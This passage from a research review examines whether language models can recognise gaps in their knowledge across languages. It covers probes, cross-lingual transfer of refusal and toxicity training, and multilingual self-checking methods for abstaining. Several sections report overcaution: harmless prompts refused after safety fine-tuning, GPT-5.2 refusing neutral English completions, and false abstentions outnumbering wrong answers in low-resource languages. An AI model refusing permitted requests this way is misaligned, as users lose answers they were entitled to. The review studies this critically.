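### A signal that the replies don't reflect

A model may have the signal and still answer as if it didn't. To test this, Xiao and colleagues gave two Qwen2.5 models questions with false premises, with and without a hint that the premise might be false. The table shows the share of questions each model handled correctly.

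| Language | 7B, no hint (%) | 7B, hint (%) | 72B, no hint (%) | 72B, hint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.61 | 41.50 | 58.50 | 72.11 |
| Vietnamese | 19.73 | 44.22 | 61.90 | 68.03 |
| Thai | 19.73 | 32.65 | 55.10 | 67.35 |
| Malay | 19.05 | 37.41 | 55.78 | 73.47 |
| Khmer | 8.16 | 11.56 | 33.33 | 44.90 |
| Lao | 0.68 | 2.04 | 31.29 | 38.10 |

In Vietnamese, the hint more than doubled the 7B model's score, to slightly above its English score. In Lao, its score rose from 0.68% to 2.04%. These percentages match a test of 147 questions, so the model went from one correct reply to three. The 7B model probably lacked something more basic in Lao, such as the ability to understand the questions or write a usable reply. The 72B model did far better in Lao even without the hint.

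Xiao and colleagues conclude that models don't make full use of the information they represent internally. That is plausible, but they tested only questions with false premises. A hint that made the model more likely to reject any question would also raise its scores on this test. To rule this out, researchers would need to give the same hint with questions whose premises are true and count how many the model rejects.

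Zoumpoulidi and colleagues did include solvable problems in their study of unsolvable mathematics. They trained one probe on English, French and Greek together, and it was never significantly worse than a separate probe for each language. Because the probe was trained on all three, this did not test transfer between languages. They also measured how often the model's written verdict agreed with the probe's. On unsolvable Greek problems, agreement for Gemma 4 31B was 29% with an ordinary prompt and 79% with one that allowed the model to report that a problem had no solution. In English, the figures were 27% and 76%.

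With the second prompt, however, Gemma and the two Qwen3 models also rejected more solvable problems in French and Greek than in English. When permitted to decline, these models gave replies that matched the internal signal more closely on unsolvable problems, but partly because they declined more readily in general.

### Predicting whether the model's own answer is right

Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, studied ordinary gaps in knowledge, labeling each question by whether the model's own answer in that language was right. Their probe takes a weighted average of the activations at all layers and estimates the probability that the model's answer is correct:

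h̄ = Σ α_ℓ h_ℓ, p = σ(v · h̄ + b)

The layer weights α_ℓ are positive and add up to 1, and training sets them along with v and b.

The study covered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B in English, French, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese. Questions came from MKQA, a translated set of real Google queries, and from Global MMLU with the answer options removed. GPT-4.1 models graded the answers and agreed with native speakers on 90% of a small sample, though they rejected many correct answers in Japanese.

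Kyriakou and colleagues used activations from two points, the end of the question and the end of the model's answer. A model that declines without first attempting an answer has only the first of these. The table gives results, in percentages, for probes trained in English and tested on MKQA, with Llama before the slash and Qwen after it.

| Test language | Model's answers right | Ranking score, before answering | Ranking score, after answering | Same, probe trained in test language | Calibration error, after answering |
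|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 38 / 26 | 65 / 70 | 78 / 78 | 78 / 78 | 13 / 13 |
| French | 27 / 18 | 63 / 68 | 76 / 77 | 82 / 82 | 23 / 14 |
| Spanish | 24 / 18 | 67 / 71 | 74 / 79 | 81 / 83 | 20 / 25 |
| Polish | 26 / 16 | 69 / 66 | 72 / 74 | 79 / 82 | 41 / 21 |
| Russian | 17 / 13 | 69 / 70 | 74 / 70 | 83 / 79 | 52 / 25 |
| Japanese | 14 / 12 | 64 / 61 | 64 / 78 | 80 / 87 | 68 / 20 |

The English probes ranked answers better than chance in every language, though they usually scored 5 to 9 points below a probe trained in the test language. The signal was weaker before the model answered, including in English.

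For Llama, ranking transferred much better than calibration. The English probe had a calibration error of 68% in Japanese. Only 14% of Llama's Japanese answers were right, so the probe must have rated most of them as probably correct. A probe trained in Japanese had an error of about 10%. Kyriakou and colleagues found that calibration transferred best between languages in which the model was about equally accurate, so an English probe is likely to be poorly calibrated in low-resource languages, where models are usually less accurate.

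Ranking transferred best between languages of the same family and script. A French probe on Qwen scored 82% in Spanish, as high as in French, and 64% in Japanese. But similarity does not fully explain the scores, since the same probe did better in Russian (80%) than in Polish (73%) or English (70%), and on Llama the French probe reached 77% in Japanese.

Removing the middle layers damaged the probes most, while removing later layers sometimes improved transfer. These results agree with those of Xiao and colleagues, and with Zhou and colleagues' finding that the last layer gives poor confidence estimates outside English.

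The next table compares the French probe with other ways of estimating Qwen's confidence on MKQA. Each cell gives the ranking score and then the calibration error, in percent.

| Method | Spanish | Russian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| French probe, after answering | 82 / 20 | 80 / 16 | 64 / 16 |
| Probability of the written answer | 81 / 61 | 79 / 62 | 81 / 56 |
| Confidence the model states | 75 / 59 | 72 / 61 | 67 / 72 |
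| Probability of "true" when asked about its answer | 30 / 19 | 43 / 12 | 60 / 13 |
| Difference between average right and wrong activations | 65 / 45 | 73 / 41 | 83 / 23 |

The probability of the written answer, averaged over its tokens, needs no training in any language. It ranked answers about as well as the probe in Spanish and Russian, and much better in Japanese. The probe's main advantage here is calibration. Asking the model whether its answer is true gave low calibration errors of 12% to 19%, but these almost equal the share of answers that were right, as they would if the model gave nearly every answer a probability close to zero.

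### English detectors that failed elsewhere

Other studies show how much transfer depends on the model and on which activations a probe uses. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) trained small neural networks, rather than linear probes, to recognize wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions in English and Arabic. The networks used summaries of how activations and attention change from layer to layer, along with token probabilities. The table gives their ranking scores.

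| Model | English detector in English (%) | Arabic detector in Arabic (%) | English detector in Arabic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 67.3 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Aya-23-8B | 82.9 | 76.0 | 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.8 | 70.6 | 66.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 71.5 | 79.4 | 63.4 |
| ALLaM-7B | 69.9 | 64.7 | 50.7 |
| SILMA-9B | 70.0 | 78.9 | 43.3 |

Transfer was nearly complete for the first three models and absent for the last two, whose developers built or adapted them for Arabic. SILMA had a strong signal in Arabic, but the English detector failed to pick it up. Alansari and colleagues suggest that heavy optimization for Arabic weakened the alignment between Arabic and English. The test set had only about 190 questions, so small differences mean little, but the contrast between Phi-4-mini and SILMA is far too large to be due to chance.

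In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested Mistral and Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on questions about capitals, countries and official languages. A detector trained and tested in the same language worked well even where the model knew little. On capitals, the models' accuracy was 64% lower in Bengali than in English, but the detector's ranking score was only 6% lower, so the models have a usable signal in Bengali.

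Detectors trained only in English mostly missed the signal in other languages. On the three kinds of factual question, ranking scores fell by an average of 20% to 25% in German and 25% to 38% in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. For questions about capitals in Urdu, the score fell from about 80% to 52%, which is almost chance. One detector trained on all the languages scored about as well as detectors trained in the test language.

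Datta and colleagues took activations from the final layer, at the first token of the answer. The model is then choosing a token in a particular script, so language-specific information should be strong. Xiao and colleagues also saw transfer weaken in the last layers. The English detector might have worked better with activations from a middle layer, but Datta and colleagues did not report testing this across languages.

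### Gaps in knowledge are harder to detect

These studies cover different kinds of not knowing, and the clearest results come from the easiest kinds. A model can reject "When did Google release ChatGPT?" because the question contradicts what it knows about who released ChatGPT. When a question is about an invented novelist, the unfamiliar name is a cue. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found features in Gemma 2 models that respond to unfamiliar names of several kinds, including people and songs. A model has neither cue when it recognizes both Jane Austen and *Pride and Prejudice* but cannot connect them in Telugu.

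Probes reached about 87% accuracy on false premises in the language they were trained on and at least 93% on invented entities. Kyriakou and colleagues' English probes, which used activations from before the model answered, had ranking scores of 65% and 70% on MKQA in English. Accuracy and ranking scores are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that tests built on invented entities will make a model look better at recognizing its own limits than it is.

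A probe can also transfer without any information about which questions the model can answer in the new language. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that a signal of problem difficulty in the early layers transfers well across 21 languages. In the earlier example, a model can answer 70 of 100 questions in English and 40 of those 70 in Telugu. Suppose a probe identifies the 70 perfectly but gives each question the same score in Telugu as in English. It will rank the 40 questions the model can answer in Telugu above the 30 it can answer in neither language, but it will do no better than chance at ranking them above the 30 it can answer only in English. The two groups of 30 are the same size, so the probe's ranking score in Telugu will be 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%.

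Kyriakou and colleagues' results are close to what such a probe would produce. Their English probes scored 78% in English after the model had answered. If the probes gave each question the same score in every language, and the models knew nothing in other languages that they didn't also know in English, the expected scores outside English would be 70% to 74% for Llama and 74% to 75% for Qwen. The measured scores were 64% to 76% for Llama and 70% to 79% for Qwen. This calculation is rough, and the probes may well pick up more than difficulty. An overall ranking score cannot show whether they do without separate results for the questions that the model can answer only in English.

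### From a probe's score to a refusal

A signal shared across languages makes it possible for English abstention training to carry over, but doesn't guarantee it. None of these studies trained a model to decline and then checked whether its refusals followed the signal. Fine-tuning could tie refusals to some other feature of the English examples, as it seems to have done with Moon's OLMo 3 model. Even then, a probe trained on the original model would work just as well.

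Researchers can test whether an internal signal affects behavior by changing it and observing the replies, as Kumaran and colleagues did with confidence in English. Rahbar ran a similar test across languages, but for grammar. Adding one language's grammar direction to the model's activations while it processed another language strengthened its preference for correct sentences more than adding a random direction did. This held on average for all 17 source languages, and the effect did not clearly weaken with distance between languages. So an internal direction from one language can influence behavior in another, at least for grammar. An equivalent test for abstention would train a model on English refusals, shift its signal of not knowing while it processes Thai questions, and count how often it declines to answer.

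A developer could also use a probe without training the model to decline. Software would run the probe on each question and return a refusal in the user's language whenever the score was too low. Xiao and colleagues propose a similar system, in which a language detector selects the projection for each question. This would stop the model from answering despite a low score, but a threshold chosen in one language could still fail in another. With Llama's English probe, a threshold chosen on English questions would let through most wrong answers in Japanese.

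## What refusal and toxicity training show about transfer between languages

Researchers have directly tested transfer between languages more often for safety training than for abstention. Several have trained a model on English examples to avoid toxic text or refuse harmful requests, then tested it in a dozen or more languages. Their results are evidence about abstention only to the extent that it depends on the same mechanisms inside a model as these safety behaviors.

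### Training against toxic text

The clearest success is reported in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024). Li, Yong and Bach used DPO to train small multilingual models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They then tested the models in 17 languages on prompts likely to provoke toxic text, sampling 25 short continuations of each prompt. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic.

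| Model | Before training (%) | After English-only training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 46.8 | 3.9 |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | 45.6 | 6.3 |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | 49.2 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 64.2 | 20.1 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 55.5 | 21.4 |
| Aya-23, 8 billion | 56.8 | 23.2 |

The four larger models improved less, probably because Li and colleagues trained less than 2% of their parameters.

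In mGPT, the researchers traced the effect to 36 of the model's 196,608 neurons. Some of these neurons make toxic words more likely in several languages at once. Turning down all 36, without any training, cut the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. After the English training, the same neurons were less active in every language.

Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the languages with the least text in mGPT's pretraining. Li and colleagues measured how reliably they could match a sentence to its English translation by comparing mGPT's activations. The better this worked for a language, the more toxicity fell in that language (correlation 0.73). All 17 languages are high- or mid-resource, so the study provides no evidence about low-resource languages like Telugu. The training also made the models' text less fluent and, in most of the larger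 models, less varied.

A model can pass a toxicity test by suppressing one kind of output everywhere, but it should say "I don't know" only when it doesn't know the answer. The toxicity result shows that English training can change behavior in other languages through shared neurons. It doesn't show that case-by-case judgment can transfer the same way.

### Refusing harmful requests in 12 languages

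Refusing harmful requests is a closer comparison to saying "I don't know" because it is also selective. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) used DPO to train two Llama 3.1 models that initially gave harmful answers to most harmful requests. The training data came from RefusEU, a dataset they built in 12 European languages, in which the preferred reply is always a refusal. The table shows how often the models still gave harmful answers on 1,400 test requests per language. The low-resource group is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

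| Training languages | Training pairs | 8B, high-resource (%) | 8B, low-resource (%) | 70B, high-resource (%) | 70B, low-resource (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

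Training on English pairs alone eliminated most of the harmful answers in every language. For the 70B model, training in all 12 languages worked much better than English alone for the low-resource languages. In Slovenian, for example, the rate of harmful answers was 19.8% after English-only training and 1.5% after training in all 12. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English alone is not enough.

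Some of that improvement may come from the amount of data, since the 12-language set had 12 times as many pairs as the English one. The 8B model showed the opposite pattern, giving fewer harmful answers in low-resource languages after English-only training than after 12-language training. The paper describes the 12-language data as best for both models, but its averages contradict this for the 8B model.

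Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model in one language at a time, and English was the best choice overall. In 7 of the other 11 languages, the model gave fewer harmful answers after training in English than after training in the language itself. In Latvian, for example, the rate was 6.2% after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training. After training only in Latvian, the model gave harmful answers to 35% of English requests. Training may transfer best from the language a model handles best, which would favor English for abstention training too.

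The decision to refuse transferred better than the ability to word the refusal in the user's language. After English-only training, the share of the 8B model's replies that were in the language of the request fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The 70B model almost always used the right language. Among ready-made models, gpt-oss-20b was one of the safest, giving harmful answers to at most 2% of requests, but it almost always refused in English. A model trained to say "I don't know" could likewise fail its users by saying it in English when they wrote in another language.

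The training had little effect on general knowledge. Average scores on Global MMLU fell by at most about 0.3 points for either model. Written replies got worse by more than this, as their correctness usually fell, most of all in low-resource languages.

### False refusals and differences between models

The RefusEU test contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) paired harmful prompts with similarly worded harmless ones in up to 60 languages. They then fine-tuned several models on refusals and helpful answers in many languages.

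| Model | Stage | Harmful prompts answered harmfully (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Before | 21.5 | 2.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 4.3 | 28.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | DPO added | 2.9 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Before | 15.9 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Supervised fine-tuning | 1.7 | 14.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO added | 2.0 | 5.3 |

Cheng and colleagues saw the same sequence in English abstention training. The false refusal rates here are probably too high, because safety experts fluent in the languages agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. The training also helped almost as much in languages it did not include as in those it did. This is encouraging for transfer, but the training data was multilingual, not just English.

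Neuwinger and colleagues found no consistent English advantage among existing models. Olmo 3.1 32B gave harmful answers to none of the original English prompts in one benchmark but to 13.7% of the translated variants. Llama 3.3 70B gave harmful answers more often to the originals (13.0%) than to the variants (5.3%). *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) also found large differences between models. After training on high-resource languages only, Gemma 2 9B gave harmful answers to 1.2% of requests on a multilingual test, compared with 5.9% for Qwen3 8B. Successful transfer in one model is therefore weak evidence that the same training will transfer in another.

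### Preferences for better replies

Another comparison is general preference training, which teaches a model which of two replies is better without focusing on safety. *CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) used a reward model, a model that scores replies, which was built on a multilingual model but trained only on English preferences. It picked the better of two replies 88.2% of the time on average across 23 other languages.

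They had each model write 64 replies to a prompt and scored them all. They then paired the best reply with one scoring about two standard deviations below the average and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. DPO uses only the order of the two replies, so they argue that the reward model has to rank replies consistently within each language, even if a score of 5 means something different in Danish and Italian. Kyriakou and colleagues found a similar split in their probes, whose ranking transferred better than their calibration.

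The gains in new languages were small. After training in seven languages, EuroLLM-9B improved by 0.5 points in Norwegian, 0.4 in Portuguese and 0.2 in Swedish. Ordinary fine-tuning on translated replies lowered its scores by 5 to 8 points in the same three languages. All the languages in the training experiments are European and use the Latin script.

A reward model trained in English can score a clear Danish reply above a muddled one. The main difficulty in building abstention data would remain, because a developer would still have to grade the language model's answers in Danish to know when "I don't know" is the better reply.

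Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025), in *CAPO*, changed the DPO loss itself. CAPO stands for "confidence-aware preference optimization", and its loss is

L = −E[ log σ( β( log π(y₊|x) − log π(y₋|x) ) + α log π(y₊|x) / log π(y₋|x) ) ]

The ratio at the end, which they call confidence, compares the probabilities the model assigns to the preferred and rejected replies. It doesn't measure whether either reply is true. The probabilities can be far apart even when both replies are false, if one is fluent and the other clumsy.

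The ratio also behaves differently from the paper's description. If the logarithms are −20 for the preferred reply and −40 for the rejected one, the ratio is 0.5. If the model has them the wrong way round, the ratio is 2, so it is higher when the model is wrong. With the paper's settings (β = 0.1, α = 2), the extra term cuts the loss on the wrongly ranked pair from 2.13 to 0.13. The term seems to soften the penalty for pairs the model gets wrong, which may help when some pairs have unreliable labels.

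Pokharel and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer human-corrected translations to raw machine output, using 800 pairs of translations from English into eight languages. They then tested it on conversation prompts in three languages that were not part of this training, and GPT-4 Turbo graded the replies from 1 to 10.

| Language | Untrained | DPO | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 7.01 | 6.93 | 7.40 |
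| Spanish | 6.73 | 7.07 | 7.09 |
| Japanese | 6.85 | 6.71 | 7.18 |

With 80 samples per language, some of these differences may be noise. On a test of following instructions exactly, CAPO scored 29% in Japanese and DPO scored 23%, but their scores were nearly equal in French and Spanish. The results suggest that some preferences for better writing transfer to unseen languages, but they provide no evidence about whether the ability to recognize gaps in knowledge also transfers.

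### Refusals by deployed models

Commercial models can also refuse more often in one language than in another, though the cause is harder to identify. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Njuguna and Feng, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 4,900 unfinished sentences about social groups, such as "A [group] is known for...", in English and Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini refused none in either language.

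They class the 169 refusals as false because the prompts were neutral, and suggest that particular English words triggered them. Calling the refusals false is debatable, since about 43% of GPT-5.2's English completions contained stereotypes, and declining to finish such a sentence can be reasonable. The Swahili prompts were machine translations with known errors, including an invented word for "Sikh", so some may not have named the group. If the refusals were false, GPT-5.2 behaved better in Swahili, where its English habit of refusing did not transfer.

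*HealMed* (2026) found the opposite pattern in a medical test with 400 open-ended questions in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused no questions in English, six (1.5%) in Swahili and eight (2.0%) in Zulu. GPT-5.4, o4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash refused at most one question in any language. The quality of GPT-5.4's and Gemini 3 Flash's answers did not fall in low-resource languages, so there was little reason for them to refuse more often there. The test did not separate refusals for lack of knowledge from those due to safety rules, so GPT-4o's extra refusals could be sensible caution or false alarms.

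### What the two kinds of refusal share

Safety results would be more informative about abstention if a model used the same internal process to refuse unsafe requests and to decline questions it can't answer. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* with 213 sets of four English prompts. Each set contains a question the model cannot answer, a request it should refuse for safety, and a similar but acceptable version of each. They studied three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, before and after training on both kinds of refusal.

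For each kind of refusal, they subtracted the average activations on the acceptable prompts from those on the prompts the models refused. The two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they matched best. A value of 1 would mean identical directions and 0 unrelated ones. The paper also reports that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the midpoint between them, but this follows automatically from the similarity:

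component = √((1 + similarity) / 2)

Even two unrelated directions would score 0.71, so this second figure adds no evidence of overlap.

A probe trained to separate safety refusals from acceptable requests was 81% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, about as accurate as on safety refusals. A probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where chance is 50%. Son and colleagues propose that a model first selects a refusal and then, in its last layers, the reason for it. The direction shared by both kinds of refusal promotes words such as "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between the two directions separates words about law and privacy from words about available information.

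If this account is right, safety training that makes a model refuse in Slovak may also strengthen part of what it needs to say "I don't know" in Slovak, but Son and colleagues did not test other languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. It found that activations for prompts in low-resource languages were only weakly connected to the model's English safety representations. This evidence is correlational, so the weak connection may not cause the failures to refuse.

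The knowledge prompts were also easy. Most concerned fictional, nonexistent or otherwise unsupported things, and Son and colleagues kept only sets in which all six versions of the models refused as intended. The study therefore does not cover facts that a model can recall in English but not in Slovak.

### Harm is mostly the same in every language, but knowledge is not

A model that made the same decisions in other languages as in English would do well at refusing harmful requests, because translation rarely changes whether a request is harmful. Neuwinger and colleagues had reviewers in 11 languages check "harmful" labels carried over from the English originals, and the reviewers agreed with 91% of them.

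Copying the English decision about whether to answer works much worse for knowledge questions. In Kyriakou and colleagues' study, Llama's accuracy was 24 points lower in Japanese than in English, so the right decision in English must be the wrong one in Japanese on at least 24% of the questions.

Some safety refusals also depend on what a model knows about a particular place, so the contrast is not absolute. To refuse a request to praise a regional extremist group, for example, a model has to know what the group is. Neuwinger and colleagues replaced generic terms in harmful prompts with local names and kept the rest of the wording fixed. Models failed about equally often with either version, but fewer than half of the requests they failed on were the same. English training is less likely to be enough when refusal depends on local knowledge.

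In one way, abstention might transfer more easily than refusal. A model that barely understands a harmful request in Zulu may miss the harm, but failing to understand a factual question is a good reason to decline it. This would help only if the model's confidence fell with its understanding, and in Feng and colleagues' tests, Aya's stated confidence barely varied in low-resource languages.

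## Having the model check its answer in several languages

If English abstention training fails to make a model decline to answer in Telugu, a developer can still add a check between the model's answer and the user. In their multilingual paper, Feng and colleagues designed a check in which the model comments on its own answer in several languages, then decides whether the answer is right. The method uses only prompts and changes no weights, although the paper's title includes the word "teaching". A developer can therefore use it with a model like GPT-4, whose weights are not public.

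### Five calls for one Telugu question

For a question in Telugu, the default comment languages are Kannada, Tamil and Nepali. Suppose the question is who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and the model doesn't know the answer in Telugu. The check might go like this:

1. The model answers the Telugu question with "Charlotte Brontë".
2. Asked for a paragraph in Kannada on whether that is correct, it agrees, adding that Brontë was a 19th-century English novelist.
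3. Asked for the same in Tamil, it writes that the author was Jane Austen.
4. In Nepali, it writes that Brontë is known for *Jane Eyre* and that the answer is doubtful.
5. Given the question, the answer and all three comments, it responds to the prompt "Based on the feedback, is the proposed answer True or False?" It replies "False", so the system declines to answer.

This takes five calls to the model instead of one. The last call produces only a verdict, so ordinary software can supply the "I don't know" in Telugu and the model doesn't have to learn to write it.

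The method can only accept or reject the first answer. In this example the Tamil comment contains the right author, but the user still gets "I don't know". (A simpler relative of the method has the model answer in several languages and decline if the answers disagree.)

### Four ways to choose the comment languages

Feng and colleagues compared comments in the question's own language, in English, in three randomly chosen languages, and in three related languages. The table gives abstain accuracy. Every column except the first shows averages for the seven low-resource languages.

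| Language of the comments | GPT-4, M-MMLU, high-resource | GPT-4, M-MMLU | GPT-4, M-Hellaswag | Aya-13B, M-MMLU | Aya-13B, M-Hellaswag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question's own | 0.728 | 0.613 | 0.478 | 0.551 | 0.501 |
| English | 0.789 | 0.617 | 0.421 | 0.599 | 0.527 |
| Random | 0.698 | 0.631 | 0.457 | 0.583 | 0.551 |
| Related | 0.785 | 0.678 | 0.592 | 0.635 | 0.577 |

Comments in related languages worked best in all four low-resource columns. In high-resource languages, English comments worked about as well. The paper's reported improvement of up to 9.2% over the best existing method is a relative gain for GPT-4 on M-MMLU, where abstain accuracy rose from 0.621 to 0.678, or 5.7 percentage points. In the other three low-resource columns, the gain was 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points.

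The GPT-4 scores also seem to rest on fewer questions than the 800 per language that the paper describes. In a check of repeated runs, the counts for Telugu add up to 129 questions, and GPT-4's main Telugu scores match whole numbers out of 129: 82 good decisions with related languages, 76 with Telugu and 71 with English. With so few questions, the standard error is about 4 points for one language and 1.5 points for the average of seven. The 6-point lead of related languages over English on M-MMLU would probably still hold, but the 1.6-point lead over back-translation on M-Hellaswag might not. The GPT-4 scores quoted earlier would also be less precise, though not by enough to explain the 16% in Malayalam.

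A higher abstain accuracy could simply mean that the model declines more. For Aya on M-MMLU, the published scores again allow an estimate of how often it declined and how well it chose, here for the low-resource languages:

| Language of the comments | Coverage (%) | Would-be errors declined, d (%) | Would-be right answers declined, f (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question's own | 40 | 62 | 57 |
| English | 31 | 72 | 64 |
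| Random | 24 | 76 | 75 |
| Related | 27 | 77 | 63 |

With random languages, Aya declined almost regardless of whether it would have been right. Related languages gave the best separation, 14 points compared with 12 for token probability, but Aya still declined nearly two-thirds of the questions it would have answered correctly.

Feng and colleagues found the same tendency more generally. In low-resource languages, false abstentions usually outnumbered wrong answers, and in high-resource languages the reverse was true. They consider this desirable, because a model that knows less should be more cautious. Such a model should decline more often, but this is useful only if the extra questions it declines are mostly ones it would have got wrong.

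### Why comments in other languages might help

Comments in one language tend to repeat each other. GPT-4 sorted sets of comments by how the comments in each set related, and it labeled far more sets redundant when all the comments were in a single language. Related languages produced more sets with conflicting comments, and abstain accuracy was highest for those sets. In the example, the model detects a problem because the Kannada and Tamil comments disagree.

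The content of the comments seems to matter more than their language. With ChatGPT on M-MMLU, the default method scored 0.443 in low-resource languages. When Feng and colleagues kept the content the same and only translated it into the related languages, the score dropped to 0.373.

The results are sensitive to details that should not matter much. With random languages, Aya scored 0.496 with two comments, 0.583 with three and 0.500 with four. The researchers describe performance as leveling off at three, but it peaks there, at the default setting, and the drop on either side is larger than most of the differences between language choices. Decisions also varied when the researchers sampled new comments. Across three runs, the model made the same decision every time on only 74% of the Telugu questions in M-MMLU, so a Telugu speaker who asked again would sometimes get an answer instead of a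 refusal, or the reverse.

### What counts as a related language

To pick related languages, Feng and colleagues used Lang2vec, a resource that describes each language with lists of numbers. It covers six attributes: syntax, geography, ancestry, phonology (how the sounds work), inventory (which sounds there are) and a combined set of features. With v_a and v′_a for two languages' lists on attribute a, the paper defines their distance as

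dist = (1/6) Σ_a (v_a · v′_a) / (‖v_a‖ ‖v′_a‖)

and selects the three languages with the smallest values. But this formula is the average cosine similarity, which is largest for the most similar languages. Following it literally would select the least similar ones. The printed lists show that the experiments mostly did the sensible thing, since Telugu got Kannada, Tamil and Nepali, and German got Dutch, English and French.

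The languages chosen as related to Chinese, however, were Arabic, Slovak and Danish. Those for Arabic were Chinese, Slovak and Danish, and those for Slovak were Chinese, Arabic and Danish. The "related" scores for these three languages therefore don't test relatedness. Gaps in the database might explain the choices, because languages with little recorded information could look alike.

The study also doesn't show what happens to low-resource languages outside South Asia. The seven it covers are all from that region. Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam are Dravidian, and Bengali, Nepali and Marathi are Indo-Aryan. Each has close relatives or neighbors among the available comment languages. Yoruba would have none, because the only other African language in the pool is Arabic.

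The researchers also tried choosing languages by culture, using clusters from the World Values Survey. With ChatGPT on M-MMLU, this raised the score on low-resource languages from 0.443 to 0.532. They conclude that culture is a driving factor in multilingual abstention.

Choosing languages by culture also changed how well-resourced they were, though. By default, Tamil got comments in Malayalam, Marathi and Kannada, all low-resource languages. The cultural cluster gave it Arabic, Hindi and Bengali, of which the first two are mid-resource. Choosing by phonology gave it Chinese, Italian and Dutch, and that method had the second-highest low-resource score, 0.502. ChatGPT may simply have written better comments in languages it knew better. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the most distant languages, which for Tamil were presumably well-resourced, scored only 0.418. Even 0.532 is a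 modest score, since the better of always answering and always declining would score at least 0.5.

### A second model as the commentator

GPT-4 is stronger overall than Aya-13B, but Aya's developers built it for many languages. Feng and colleagues therefore had Aya comment on GPT-4's answers. On M-MMLU this raised abstain accuracy in low-resource languages from 0.678 to 0.715. Accuracy rose most in Telugu, from 0.636 to 0.735, and barely changed in Marathi. In high-resource languages the average fell, so a developer would want to use Aya's comments only for some languages.

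The best method also depends on the task. On Belebele's reading questions, comments in related languages scored 0.639 in low-resource languages, more than any existing method. In high-resource languages they scored 0.791, slightly below token probability and INSTRUCT and further below self-consistency (0.814). The four extra calls don't improve results in a high-resource language such as German if the model's probabilities there are already useful.

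### When the comments are wrong

A model that doesn't know who wrote a book may also write false comments about it. In the Telugu example, two confident comments in favor of Brontë could have outweighed the Tamil one. In *CausalAbstain*, Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether the comments should have any influence.

Their method also needs no training. The model first judges its answer "True" or "False" three times without comments. It then writes three comments in each of three languages and gives a verdict with each one, which makes nine more verdicts. The method converts each set of three verdicts into a probability that the answer is true, about 0.73 if all three were "True" and 0.58 if two were. It then compares two quantities:

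direct effect = JSD(D, U)

effect of comments in language i = JSD(D_i, D)

D is the distribution of direct verdicts, D_i the distribution after comments in language i, and U an even split between true and false. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different two distributions are:

JSD(P, R) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ R log(R/M), where M is the average of P and R.

The method uses the majority of the direct verdicts if the direct effect is at least as large as the effect of the comments in every language. Otherwise, it uses the nine verdicts given with comments. Suppose the model judges "Charlotte Brontë" true twice and false once, which gives a direct effect of 0.0034. If the Tamil comments lead to one "True" and two "False", their effect is 0.0137, so the method uses the nine verdicts given with comments.

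As described, however, this comparison can never change the decision. The method ignores the comments only if, in every language, the verdicts given with comments are at least as close to the direct verdicts as an even split is. Verdicts that close must have the same majority in each language as the direct verdicts, so counting all nine votes would give the same result. With an odd number of verdicts per language, the whole procedure is equivalent to a majority vote among the verdicts given with comments.

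The published results largely agree. Sun and colleagues also tested a version that always uses the comments. On M-Hellaswag, with Aya and ChatGPT, this version and the full method had identical scores in 11 of 16 combinations of model and language. On M-MMLU, the full method scored about 2 points higher on average. The rule can't explain that difference, but separate runs or malformed verdicts could.

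The method does add voting, so one bad comment affects one verdict in nine, whereas in the original method it can influence the model's only judgment. The table gives abstain accuracy averaged over Bengali, Telugu, Nepali and Kannada.

| Model and dataset | One judgment on comments in related languages | Vote, comments in the question's language | Vote, comments in several languages |
|---|---|---|---|
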